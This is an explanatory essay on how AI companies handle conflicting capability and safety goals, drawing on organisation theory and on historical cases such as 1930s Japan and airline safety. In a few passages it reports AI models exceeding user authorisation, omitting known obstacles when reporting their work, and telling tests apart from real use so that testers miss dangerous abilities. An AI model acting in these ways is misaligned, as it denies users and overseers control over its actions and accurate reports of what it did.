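# Pursuing AI capability and safety at once: internal conflict and credible commitment

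## What it means to pursue capability and safety at once

Organisations often commit to two priorities that they cannot both meet in full. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a current example. They pursue capability growth, which means making AI systems able to do more through training, research, computing power and deployment, and they promise the public that they will limit the risks. Much of the time they can do both, but the two goals can conflict over release dates. For example, a company's sales staff may want to release a newly trained model now, while its testers want six more weeks.

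Releasing a model sooner makes it less safe, because testers use the weeks before a release to find out which safeguards it needs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that skips these tests cannot know whether its own model poses the same possible risk. Some releases are also permanent. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, postponed a model that anyone would have been able to download. According to *OpenAI*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr, he wanted more safety tests first because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once they are public. A company can still withdraw a model that it runs only on its own servers.

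A company that delays releasing a model loses revenue and competitive position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Six weeks at that rate comes to about $7.7 billion, though only part of that is at risk because older models would keep selling during a delay. Leads in this industry are also small. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released two newer models of its own on the day Google opened Carbon to its subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google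 Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

OpenAI faced a real version of this choice on 28 September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The parallel is loose because OpenAI replaced the model rather than just testing it for longer.

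The wait also did not settle everything. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes tests in which OpenAI found its new models more likely than the older GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Testing has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testers can therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. The company in the example has to weigh a loss it can estimate in dollars against a gain in safety it can hardly measure.

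### The companies and what they promise

A frontier developer builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to limit risk, for example by testing, adding safeguards or delaying a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a commitment on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. He said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

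That promise doesn't specify what test a model must pass or who will judge the result. Developers try to supply these details in a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions, usually by setting thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Some of these practices are starting to become law in a few jurisdictions, but most are still voluntary.

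Five companies make most of the promises at issue.

- **OpenAI** makes ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the company offers Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. It places both models at the "Critical" threshold of its framework for cybersecurity, and it says that it holds releases to a very high bar for safety and alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches human intentions and values).
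- **Anthropic** builds Claude. Researchers who left OpenAI with concerns about safety founded it in 2021, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) recounts. Besides promising to pace its work, it has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to staff, models and records.
- **Google DeepMind** is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) presents Gemini 4 Carbon as the most powerful of them. Google assesses its frontier models under a Frontier Safety Framework and brings in independent testers, a process that it set out for an earlier model in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).
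- **Meta**, which owns Facebook, released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) it promises to train, evaluate and release its most capable models by the standards of its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and it rated the risk that remained with safeguards as moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).
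- **xAI** builds the Grok models and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk echoed Amodei's call in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown. His company also rents out computing power: Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported.

It is debatable whether xAI still belongs at the frontier. Grok 4.7 scored 34 on the index, compared with 59 for Carbon, although Tom's Hardware noted that Grok beat Carbon on knowledge work.

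### Three relations between goals

Capability and safety can support each other, compete for the same resources, or require opposite choices in the same decision. It is useful to know which is happening, because a remedy for one may not work for another.

Safety and capability often support each other, and companies like to talk about it. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding a disaster requires the same qualities. Research on hallucination, in which a model gives confident false answers, is a good example. Bengio and colleagues class unreliability as a risk of AI, and a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product. Carbon had the lowest hallucination score of its generation, which Tom's Hardware said could become a selling point. Similarly, Meta trained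 Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission, and people will trust an agent with more of their affairs if it protects their privacy. Companies already have a profit motive for this kind of safety work, so an outsider who sees a company doing it learns little about what that company would do if safety were expensive.

Capability and safety compete when they need the same people, chips or time. In its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, Anthropic wrote that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. It gave no figure for safety, but earlier that month it had disclosed that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers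 only one week, leaves out staff, and depends on what Anthropic chooses to count as safety.

Managers can adjust the percentage of resources that goes to safety, to 8% or 12% for example, and a company with more money can spend more on both capability and safety. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, and Amodei said the same day that more of its talent would have to go into double- and triple-checking its systems. But it is harder to buy more time for that work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic conceded in its filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

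Other decisions are binary, with no percentage to adjust. On any given day, OpenAI either offered GPT-6.1 Astra to the public or did not. Jain described a related conflict in the model's behaviour, between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it runs into obstacles. A persistent model finishes more work, but it can also exceed what the user authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI was withholding a model that was in one respect better.

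Developers can lower the stakes of such choices by splitting them into smaller ones. Google first gave Carbon to a select group of cybersecurity experts, planned to widen access to trusted partners in stages, and later opened it to paying subscribers. Developers still have to decide at each stage whether to go ahead, but an early mistake affects fewer people.

The six-week example contains two of these relations. If the testers need six weeks because they are short of staff and chips, they are competing for resources, and a bigger budget might cut the wait to three weeks. But more money may not shorten some of the testing. Google's engineers have watched Carbon work on a single problem for days, and a tester who wants to know how a model behaves on the fifth day has to let it run for five days. When more spending no longer reduces the wait, someone must still choose between finishing the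 tests and releasing the model sooner.

People also disagree about which relation holds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards careful practices, but grants in the same passage that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this account, building the best model both helps and harms safety.

### Whose goals they are

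"The company must choose" is shorthand, because an organisation consists of leaders, research teams, sales staff, lawyers, directors and investors, who may want different things and have different means of getting them.

AI developers have had this disagreement in public. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared Coxon's view of the danger but believed that the company was trying its best. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported all of these statements in one week's news. People with similar knowledge, some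 at the same company, drew different conclusions about what their employer should do.

Formal power is divided as well. Anthropic's seven founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either, according to The Tech Portal. This protects the founders from a shareholder revolt over a delayed model, but the company still needs revenue to pay its suppliers. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

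A public statement may reflect a compromise among such parties. In its prospectus, Anthropic used the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times. It also warned that it could not assure investors of achieving that purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out. Both founders who care about the mission and lawyers who worry about lawsuits could accept such a document. Compromise is a reasonable inference, but the drafting history is private, and companies that sell shares routinely warn that they may not achieve their goals.

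A company can also sound different to different audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Weeks later, in a speech, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary and attached no condition about rivals. He may have changed his position, since he announced several unilateral steps in his November essay. Or the prospectus may reflect what lawyers and finance staff would accept, while the speech reflects what the founders believe. An outsider cannot tell from the two texts alone which explanation is right, and the answer matters to anyone relying on the promise.

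This raises two questions. The first is how organisations come to make commitments that they cannot all keep, and how they carry on afterwards. They often do so through what Richard Cyert and James March called quasi-resolution, which means handling conflicting goals without making them consistent. The second is when outsiders should believe a safety commitment. A commitment is credible if the organisation that made it will still want to keep it, or cannot break it, when it has a model ready to release and a rival has just released its own.

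## How organisations live with goals that conflict

Cyert and March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, whereas economics textbooks usually treat it as one decision-maker that wants profit. The groups in the coalition want different things, and each stays only while it gets enough of them. A sales manager wants a full warehouse so that no customer has to wait, while a finance manager wants an empty one because stock ties up cash. They bargain, and the firm ends up with targets that both can accept.

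Promises about policy help to hold a coalition together, as wages and dividends do. For example, a firm might adopt a safety policy partly because some of its best researchers would otherwise leave. Groups may also agree to back each other's programmes (logrolling). Each promise meets a different group's demand, often at a different time, so nobody has to check whether the firm can keep all of them.

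The goals that come out of this bargaining work as constraints, or levels the firm has to meet. A limit of five accidents a quarter, for example, gives managers no reason to go from five accidents to none, and it doesn't specify how much profit they should give up to prevent an accident.

In Cyert and March's account of quasi-resolution, firms divide the problem among departments, so that the sales department handles sales and the safety department handles accidents (local rationality). Firms accept any option that is good enough on each target instead of searching for the best one, which leaves more options that several departments can agree to (acceptable-level decisions). They also deal with problems one at a time, as they come up (sequential attention), so they can hold two targets for years without ever comparing them.

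Slack, meaning resources beyond what an organisation needs to keep going, helps it live with conflicting goals. In good years slack builds up as spare staff, generous budgets and unhurried schedules, and managers can use it to give each group most of what it asks for. When slack shrinks, one group's gain has to come from another group, and people start to argue about goals that had seemed compatible.

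### A haulage company over four quarters

A hypothetical haulage company wants at least $10 million of profit a quarter and no more than five accidents. At the start of the second quarter, higher fuel prices add $3 million to its costs.

| Quarter | Profit | Accidents | What managers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.0 million | 4 | Nothing, because the company met both targets |
| 2 | $8.0 million | 5 | Lengthen drivers' shifts and postpone brake repairs |
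| 3 | $10.5 million | 9 | Shorten the shifts and catch up on repairs |
| 4 | $8.5 million | 4 | Lengthen the shifts again |

Each response makes sense to a manager who has just read the last quarter's results, but over the year the company averages $9.5 million of profit and 5.5 accidents, missing both targets. It fixes every problem it notices without anyone having to decide how much profit an avoided accident is worth.

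The company began the year with profit $1 million above its target. If it had begun $3 million above, the fuel bill would have brought profit down to exactly $10 million, and the company would not have changed the shifts or the repairs. An observer might then have concluded that the company's two goals did not conflict.

Accident counts also depend on luck. The company could have postponed its repairs, had only four accidents, and concluded that repairs could wait. The problem is worse for disasters that have never happened. A company can't miss a target for them until the first one occurs, so managers who respond only to missed targets won't act to prevent it.

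Some firms deliberately focus on one goal at a time. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) describes how Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment, concentrated on quality in the early 1960s and on costs from 1965 to 1970. It then turned to expansion abroad, returned to costs in the late 1970s, and began widening its product range in the early 1980s. Komatsu's chief executive chose these periods and explained each target to the staff, whereas the haulage company's managers only react to the target they missed most recently.

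### When policy and practice come apart

The haulage company does act on its accident target in some quarters. Other organisations have a safety policy that makes little difference at any time. Sociologists call a gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account in 1977, and Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, built on their work. On this account, organisations often adopt formal structures to show outsiders that they share the accepted values, and those structures may do little to coordinate the work. For example, a company might set up a committee to show officials and customers that it reviews every new product, but let its teams keep their launch dates even if the committee hasn't met.

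Brunsson studied Swedish local governments, which have to satisfy voters with incompatible demands. In one town, voters wanted large investments but the town could afford only one. Before an election, its leading politicians drew up a list of 44 projects with a new school at the top and campaigned on building the school as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians moved it to second from last. The next budget included four other projects but not the school, and the following year the town built only a new town hall.

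The town had supported many projects in less than a year, most of them without spending much money. Brunsson's explanation is that organisations can satisfy some groups with talk, others with decisions and others with what they produce. He later called this organised hypocrisy. It is especially useful where action is expensive, because an organisation can make many inconsistent statements for far less money than it would need to act on them.

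Brunsson found that organisations kept the inconsistencies apart in several ways. In the same town, which he called Runtown, politicians quarrelled in public during some periods and got things built during others. Swedish local governments could also argue openly about taxes and welfare payments while settling city planning through long investigations. Some Runtown politicians agreed to measures within the town's government and then voted against them in the council, where they thought their job was to display disagreement.

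Brunsson also suggested that talking in favour of one thing can make it easier to do the opposite. His example was a Swedish liberal government that nationalised more of the country's industry than any socialist government had. If this also happens in AI companies, an executive's warnings about safety could reassure people who would otherwise object to faster development. He offered the idea only as a possible explanation, and one government is not much evidence for it.

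None of this requires anyone to lie, in the sense of saying something they believe is false in order to deceive. In a decoupled organisation, the people who wrote the policy may believe all of it, and the people who ignore it may never have promised anything. Brunsson likewise argued that departments acting independently can produce inconsistency even if every member is consistent. Sequential attention can be honest too, since a manager can sincerely say in March that safety comes first and then spend June worrying about profit.

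But people in such organisations can also lie. An executive who knows that teams skip the review but tells reporters that every product passes it is lying, whatever the teams' reasons. Whether Runtown's politicians lied about the school depends on what they believed during the campaign. The result was the same either way for parents who voted for the school, but the remedy differs, because replacing people for dishonesty won't help an organisation whose members were honest.

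Some scholars of corporate responsibility defend companies that state ideals they do not yet meet. When a company publishes an ideal, its staff, journalists and campaigners can quote the words back at it. The ideal may also attract recruits who will object when managers ignore it. An empty statement can therefore constrain the company some years later, so hypocrisy may be a stage on the way to better practice. This is plausible where outsiders can see the gap between what the company says and what it does, and can penalise the company for it, but vague promises make the gap hard to see.

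Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward system can be a sensible way to do so. They are responding to management writers who have called it folly to reward employees for one thing while hoping for another.

### A simulation of firms with many goals

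Taking turns looks like bad management, but trying to satisfy every goal at once may be worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal tested this with a computer simulation. Their simulated firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions and has between one and eight goals. Every decision affects every goal, and the computer draws each effect at random between 0 and 1. The firm's score on a goal is the average of the 24 effects:

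Ω(g) = [ω(1,g) + ω(2,g) + … + ω(24,g)] / 24

Here ω(1,g) is the effect of decision 1 on goal g, and so on. The firm's overall performance is its average score across all its goals, which starts at about 0.5. In each of 250 rounds, managers try reversing one decision. They keep the change only if it improves at least one goal and makes none worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 250 times and averaged the results.

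Performance rose to about 0.66 with one goal and only 0.58 with two, and with eight it stayed where it had started. If a firm's decisions don't affect one another, reversing one is as likely to hurt any given goal as to help it, so the chance that it hurts none of eight goals is one in 2⁸, or one in 256. Each firm has only 24 decisions, so about nine firms in ten have no acceptable change. Firms whose decisions did affect one another got stuck in much the same way.

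Ethiraj and Levinthal then let managers ignore some of the goals. In one version the whole firm pursued a single goal throughout, and in another each department had one or two goals. In a third the firm pursued one goal at a time, switching every 63 rounds if it had four goals and every 32 if it had eight. All of these firms did better than firms that tried to satisfy every goal at once, even though they were still scored on all the goals. Dividing the goals among departments worked best when there were eight goals. It worked less well when departments' decisions depended heavily on one another, because each department kept undoing the others' progress.

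The goals in these runs were nearly unrelated on average. Runs in which progress on one goal tended to hurt the others are more relevant to capability and safety. In those runs, sticking to a single goal damaged the rest, and alternating between goals did better. However, performance fell sharply when the firm switched goals, and frequent switching left too little time for progress on any of them.

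The simulation can show that firms may get stuck even when everyone in them wants the same things, if each decision affects several goals and managers can't weigh those goals against each other. Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that the problem becomes trivial if managers can combine the goals into one score, but they cite much research in psychology and economics on how badly people do this, even with money. The simulation itself contains no data from any industry.

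The results are harder to apply to dangerous work. Overall performance is an average, so a high profit score can make up for a terrible safety score. Simulated managers can also reverse any decision, so a firm that neglects safety for 63 rounds can spend the next 63 putting it right. An airline can't undo the loss of an aircraft, nor can a developer recall model weights it has published.

Whether to divide goals among departments also depends on the work. For companies that pursue both profit and a social purpose, Texas McCombs' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* recommends separate units when profit and social value come from different activities that need different skills, and a single unit when one activity produces both.

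### Airlines after an accident

In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD studied what airlines do after an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can sell models that seem unsafe and buy more reliable ones, but this is expensive because it may have to sell at a discount and buy at a premium. If spare resources were all that mattered, profitable airlines would make this change more readily.

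Gaba and Greve found the opposite when they combined the accident records of airlines worldwide with data on their passenger fleets. They report the figures in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Gaba and Greve argue that managers react most strongly to the goal they think their firm's survival depends on. A rich airline can survive a scandal that might ruin a weak one. So slack helps an airline pay for safety, but it can also make managers less afraid of an accident.

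INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* points to good evidence that an airline's safety record gets worse when its profits are low. Greve's explanation is that people further down the company may cut costs without seeing the effect on safety, while top managers, who decide on aircraft sales, know what an accident would do to the company. Top managers may even suspect that cost-cutting is making the airline less safe and replace aircraft to compensate. Aircraft sales are also an imperfect measure of concern for safety, since an airline short of money may simply want the cash.

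Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied accidents at large US commercial airlines between 1990 and 2007. He found that the risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and lower when they were further away in either direction, according to BYU. Dawn (2015) reports his suggestion that managers near a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. Some managers may also cut maintenance deliberately, because a small saving is enough to reach the target when they are slightly short of it. Managers who are far short cannot reach it that way, and those well above it have no need to.

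Airlines are unusual in that anyone can count crashes, newspapers name the aircraft model, and passengers can book with a competitor. Where customers can't see the danger, or the harm falls on strangers, managers may decide that survival depends on revenue and respond to a bad year by cutting safety. Managers at an AI developer that is short of money might fear that one disaster would finish the company, or that it will run out of cash before its next release. Gaba and Greve's study is a good reason to ask which they fear more, but it is not evidence that financial pressure makes AI developers careful.

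### Signs that an outsider can look for

Outsiders rarely see the bargaining inside a company, but they can often find out about dates, budgets and releases.

A company that uses sequential attention will spend more on safety or slow its releases soon after an incident, then drift back after it misses a target for revenue or market share. The haulage company's repair bills would show this pattern within a year. An annual total would hide it, so an outsider needs figures for shorter periods.

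Decoupling is more likely if a company publishes a stricter policy but keeps its staffing, spending and launch dates the same. The order of events is also informative. Brunsson distinguished decisions that set off an action from decisions that approve what officials have already done or already want to do. If a safety committee usually meets after the sales staff have announced the launch date, its decisions are probably of the second kind. A record of never delaying a launch is weaker evidence, because teams may be fixing problems before the review, and an outsider would want to know whether they did.

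In a real trade-off, someone with authority over both goals weighs them in the same decision and knowingly gives up some of one for the other. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a trade-off, since the company gave up a release and said where the model fell short. But a single decision like this also fits sequential attention, because a company that handles problems in turn would hold a model back if its latest problem happened to be about safety. Holding back another model just after missing a revenue target would be stronger evidence of a trade-off.

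## Bargains between rival units

Many organisations have nobody with the authority to trade one goal for another. Rival units are parts of the same organisation that have their own missions, leaders and budgets but compete for shared resources. Each can often block the other's plans but not impose its own. They tend to settle by adopting both programmes, even if the organisation can't afford both.

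The political scientist Jack Snyder put this kind of bargain, known as logrolling, at the centre of *Myths of Empire* (1991). He compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why great powers expand until they have more enemies than they can handle. Expansion usually costs a country more than it brings in, but some groups within the country benefit. A navy gets ships, an army gets divisions, and a manufacturer gets a protected market. These groups are small and well organised, and they have a lot at stake, while taxpayers each lose a little and seldom fight back.

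No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so the groups back each other's programmes, and the country expands further than any of them wanted. Snyder expected the worst results where a few such groups held most of the power and neither a leader nor an electorate could overrule them. He counted imperial Germany and Japan among these cases.

The "myths" are the arguments that groups use to sell their programmes, such as the claim that an enemy will back down if threatened. A group that contradicts its partner's argument puts the deal at risk, so weak arguments go unchallenged. Snyder thought leaders could eventually come to believe the myths.

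### The arithmetic of a logroll

Suppose that an army, a navy, farmers and city workers share every cost equally. The army wants a programme that costs 8 and is worth 5 to the army and nothing to anyone else. The navy wants a different programme that likewise costs 8 and is worth 5 to the navy and nothing to anyone else. Each programme therefore costs every group 2.

| Programmes adopted | Army | Navy | Farmers | Workers | Whole country |
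|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Army's only | +3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Navy's only | −2 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | −4 | −4 | −6 |

Each service would most like to have only its own programme, which would gain it 3. But the rival would lose 2, so it refuses. If the services trade support, each receives 5 and pays 4. Each gains 1, which is better than having neither programme, but the farmers and workers lose 4 each and the country as a whole loses 6.

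A superior who cared about the whole country would adopt neither programme. If the superior felt obliged to adopt one, choosing it by coin toss would still cut the loss from 6 to 3.

The deal depends on other people paying. If the services had to split both bills between themselves, each would pay 8 to receive 5, and neither would agree. The deal also depends on the farmers and workers having no veto. If they demanded programmes of their own on the same terms, all four groups would pay 8 and receive 5, a net loss of 3 each. Even then, no group would want to give up its programme alone, because it would save 2 but lose the 5 it receives.

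Logrolling can also benefit the group as a whole. If each programme were worth 9 to its sponsor, the two together would bring the country a net gain of 2, although the farmers and workers would lose as much as before. Evidence of a bargain therefore does not show that an organisation made a mistake unless there is also evidence that the programmes cost more than they were worth or interfered with each other. Foreign policy programmes often interfere with each other, because a country that arms against two rivals gives them a reason to work together.

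### Japan adopts two programmes

Japan's army and navy in the 1930s were in much the same position as the services in the example. On matters of command both answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and he rarely overruled his advisers. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, says the constitution of the time divided political and military power, an arrangement one critic called "dual government". In 1936 the government restored a rule, dropped in 1913, that only serving officers could be army and navy ministers. Either service could then bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. In January 1937 the army used this power to stop Kazushige Ugaki, a general it disliked, from forming a government.

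Nobody below the emperor could give orders to both the Japanese army and navy. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1959), the headquarters that ran Japan's war from 1937 had army and navy sections that issued separate orders and acted together only when they could reach a compromise. At conferences before the emperor, his advisers presented decisions they had already agreed on and never changed them. If nobody could compel the services to co-operate during a war, probably nobody could have done so in 1936.

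Leaders who gave ground also risked losing their own side's support. Shindo recounts in *Differing Visions of the Development of Japan as a National Defense State* that Sadao Araki, army minister from 1931 to 1934, repeatedly gave in to the finance minister and the navy in cabinet, and the army's factions stopped relying on him. Civilian leaders risked being killed. In February 1936, about 1,400 officers and men attempted a coup in Tokyo. They murdered several people, including Korekiyo Takahashi, the finance minister, who had tried to hold down military spending.

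Japan's army and navy disagreed about which way to expand. Kurono's *昭和十年代初めにおける国防国策の策定* (1999), a study of how Japan drew up its defence policy, traces the dispute to Colonel Kanji Ishiwara, who took charge of planning at the Army General Staff in August 1935. Ishiwara wanted to deal with the Soviet Union in the north first, then prepare for a decisive war with the United States. The navy answered with the slogan "Hold in the north, and advance in the south". According to Aizawa's *Japan and the Tripartite Pact*, a navy committee proposed expanding southwards gradually through migration and trade, while preparing to use force if Britain, the United States or the Netherlands interfered.

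Each plan put one direction ahead of the other, so a government could have chosen between them. Instead, the prime minister and the foreign, finance, army and navy ministers put both directions into one policy, the "Fundamentals of National Policy". They met on 30 June and 11 August 1936, according to the dates on post-war Tokyo trial exhibits listed in Cultural Japan's *Court Exh. No. 978* (1946). They reported the policy to the emperor on 15 August. The English text, in ibiblio's *Hirota Cabinet's National and Foreign Policies*, covers both directions in a single sentence: Japan would secure its position on the Asian continent and extend its influence to the South Seas.

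The ministers then set a standard for each service:

- The army would be strong enough to resist the forces that the Soviet Union could use in the Far East, with garrisons in Korea and Manchukuo (the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria) able to strike the first blow.
- The navy would be strong enough to command the western Pacific against the US Navy.

The policy contains no budget and doesn't specify which service should accept less if money ran short. Japan also couldn't control the policy's cost, since the army's standard rose with every Soviet division sent east and the navy's with every new American battleship. Kurono concludes that the agreement settled essentially none of the differences between the services.

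The ministers did, however, rank the two directions for diplomats, though not for the people buying weapons. In the part on foreign policy, they put the emphasis on the Soviet Union "for the present" and wanted better relations with Britain and the United States. A revised defence policy from the same year assumed that Japan would fight short wars against one opponent at a time, although its opponents had no reason to wait for each other. This resembles quasi-resolution, because the assumption let planners avoid comparing the two wars.

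Japan's army and navy both got more money. In the 1934–35 budget, the army received 450 million yen and the navy 488 million, together 44% of the total, according to Time. In June 1936, Tokyo newspapers expected defence spending to grow by a further £11.5 million in 1937, to more than £82 million, and to be split equally between the services (New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Defence*, 1936). The parliament then passed Japan's largest budget ever, with more than half of it for the army and navy (Time's *Japan*). A logroll would produce this kind of growing total with a roughly even split, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two budgets and the equal split was a press forecast.

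People outside the armed services could not easily check what they were paying for. In December 1936 Japan's navy minister told politicians that the navy's next building programme would be a continuous expense from 1937–38, and that publishing plans for future years would harm security. The American embassy relayed these remarks from the Japanese press in a telegram that the U.S. State Department later published.

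### What followed in Japan

The agreement did not even hold the army to a common plan. Ishiwara rejected it and submitted his own scheme, under which the army would build up war industry in Manchuria without needing the navy's consent. According to Kurono, Ishiwara's supporters lost their posts in March 1937. War with China broke out in July, and Ishiwara opposed widening it. According to Shindo, Ishiwara lost that argument too and was transferred, and the war took the resources he had wanted for industry.

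In *Japan at Cross Purposes*, a report for the British magazine The Spectator, Stein (1938) described how Japan's army and navy had each fitted the war in China into their own plans. The army wanted to secure its flank for a war with the Soviet Union, and the navy saw the war in China as a first stage in its push south. Stein wrote that by February 1938 both realised Japan could fight in only one of these directions in the next few years, but each still pressed for the one it preferred.

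At the end of 1936 Japan also left the naval treaties that had limited the main powers' fleets since 1922. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that arms control had given Japan important strategic benefits, which its naval leaders did not recognise. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the treaties, American and British leaders were confident they could outbuild Japan. The article cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who saw the failed London conference of 1936 as the start of a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

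In June 1941 the Japanese government and military high command decided to secure southern French Indochina, as both services' headquarters wanted (JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*). A week later a conference before the emperor confirmed the move south and approved secret preparations for war with the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets in late July. In December Japan attacked American and British territory while much of its army was still in China and Manchuria.

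The 1936 agreement did not settle what Japan would give up first, and the country's leaders were still avoiding that choice in July 1941. But the agreement was only one cause of all this. Japan's leaders made many decisions in the five years after it, and Germany's victories in Europe made the southern colonies look easy to take.

### Germany's fleet and grain tariffs

Snyder's account of Germany draws on the historian Eckart Kehr, who argued in 1930 that industrialists and landowners had traded support around 1900. Heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, and the big landowners of the east wanted protection from cheap foreign grain, much of it Russian. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for 19 battleships and then for 38, and a tariff law in 1902 raised the minimum duty on rye from 3.5 to 5 marks per 100 kilograms. City workers, like those in the example, helped pay for both through higher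 bread prices and taxes on what they consumed.

The fleet alarmed Britain and the tariff hurt Russian exporters, while the German army was planning for a war that would begin with an attack on France. No important group in Germany had set out to antagonise all three countries at once, but by 1907 Britain, France and Russia had settled their main colonial disputes with one another.

Later historians have doubted that the two sides struck an explicit deal, because the second navy law and the tariff were two years apart, many landowners disliked the fleet, and the navy laws needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which had its own reasons for supporting them. The events of 1909 fit the arithmetic better. The landowners had put up with the fleet while other people paid for it, but when the government, short of money largely because of the fleet, proposed a wider inheritance tax, their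 party helped to defeat it.

### McNamara's small missile defence

On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave a speech in San Francisco about defending the country against nuclear missiles. He spent much of it arguing against a large system, which might cost $40 billion. He said the Soviet Union would respond by adding warheads, leaving neither country safer. Then he announced that the United States would build a small system for about $5 billion to defend against the missiles China might have in the 1970s. He said there were "marginal grounds" for it.

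The military chiefs and several powerful senators wanted a large system, and McNamara wanted none. President Lyndon Johnson expected to face an election in 1968 and did not want opponents to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. Morton Halperin, who worked under McNamara at the Pentagon, later explained the decision as a compromise that gave each of them part of what they wanted.

This case tests only part of Snyder's theory, because nobody traded one programme for another. It is useful because Johnson, unlike any Japanese prime minister, had authority over everyone involved except the senators. He used that authority to hold the programme to an eighth of the larger cost, but not to settle whether missile defence was a good idea. Because superiors also need allies, they can limit a bargain and still prefer it to a clear choice.

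China was a real concern because it had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. But in 1969 President Richard Nixon kept much of the same equipment and changed its main purpose to protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack. The new purpose may have been sound, but keeping the equipment after its purpose changed gives reason to suspect that the stated threat from China was not the main reason for buying it.

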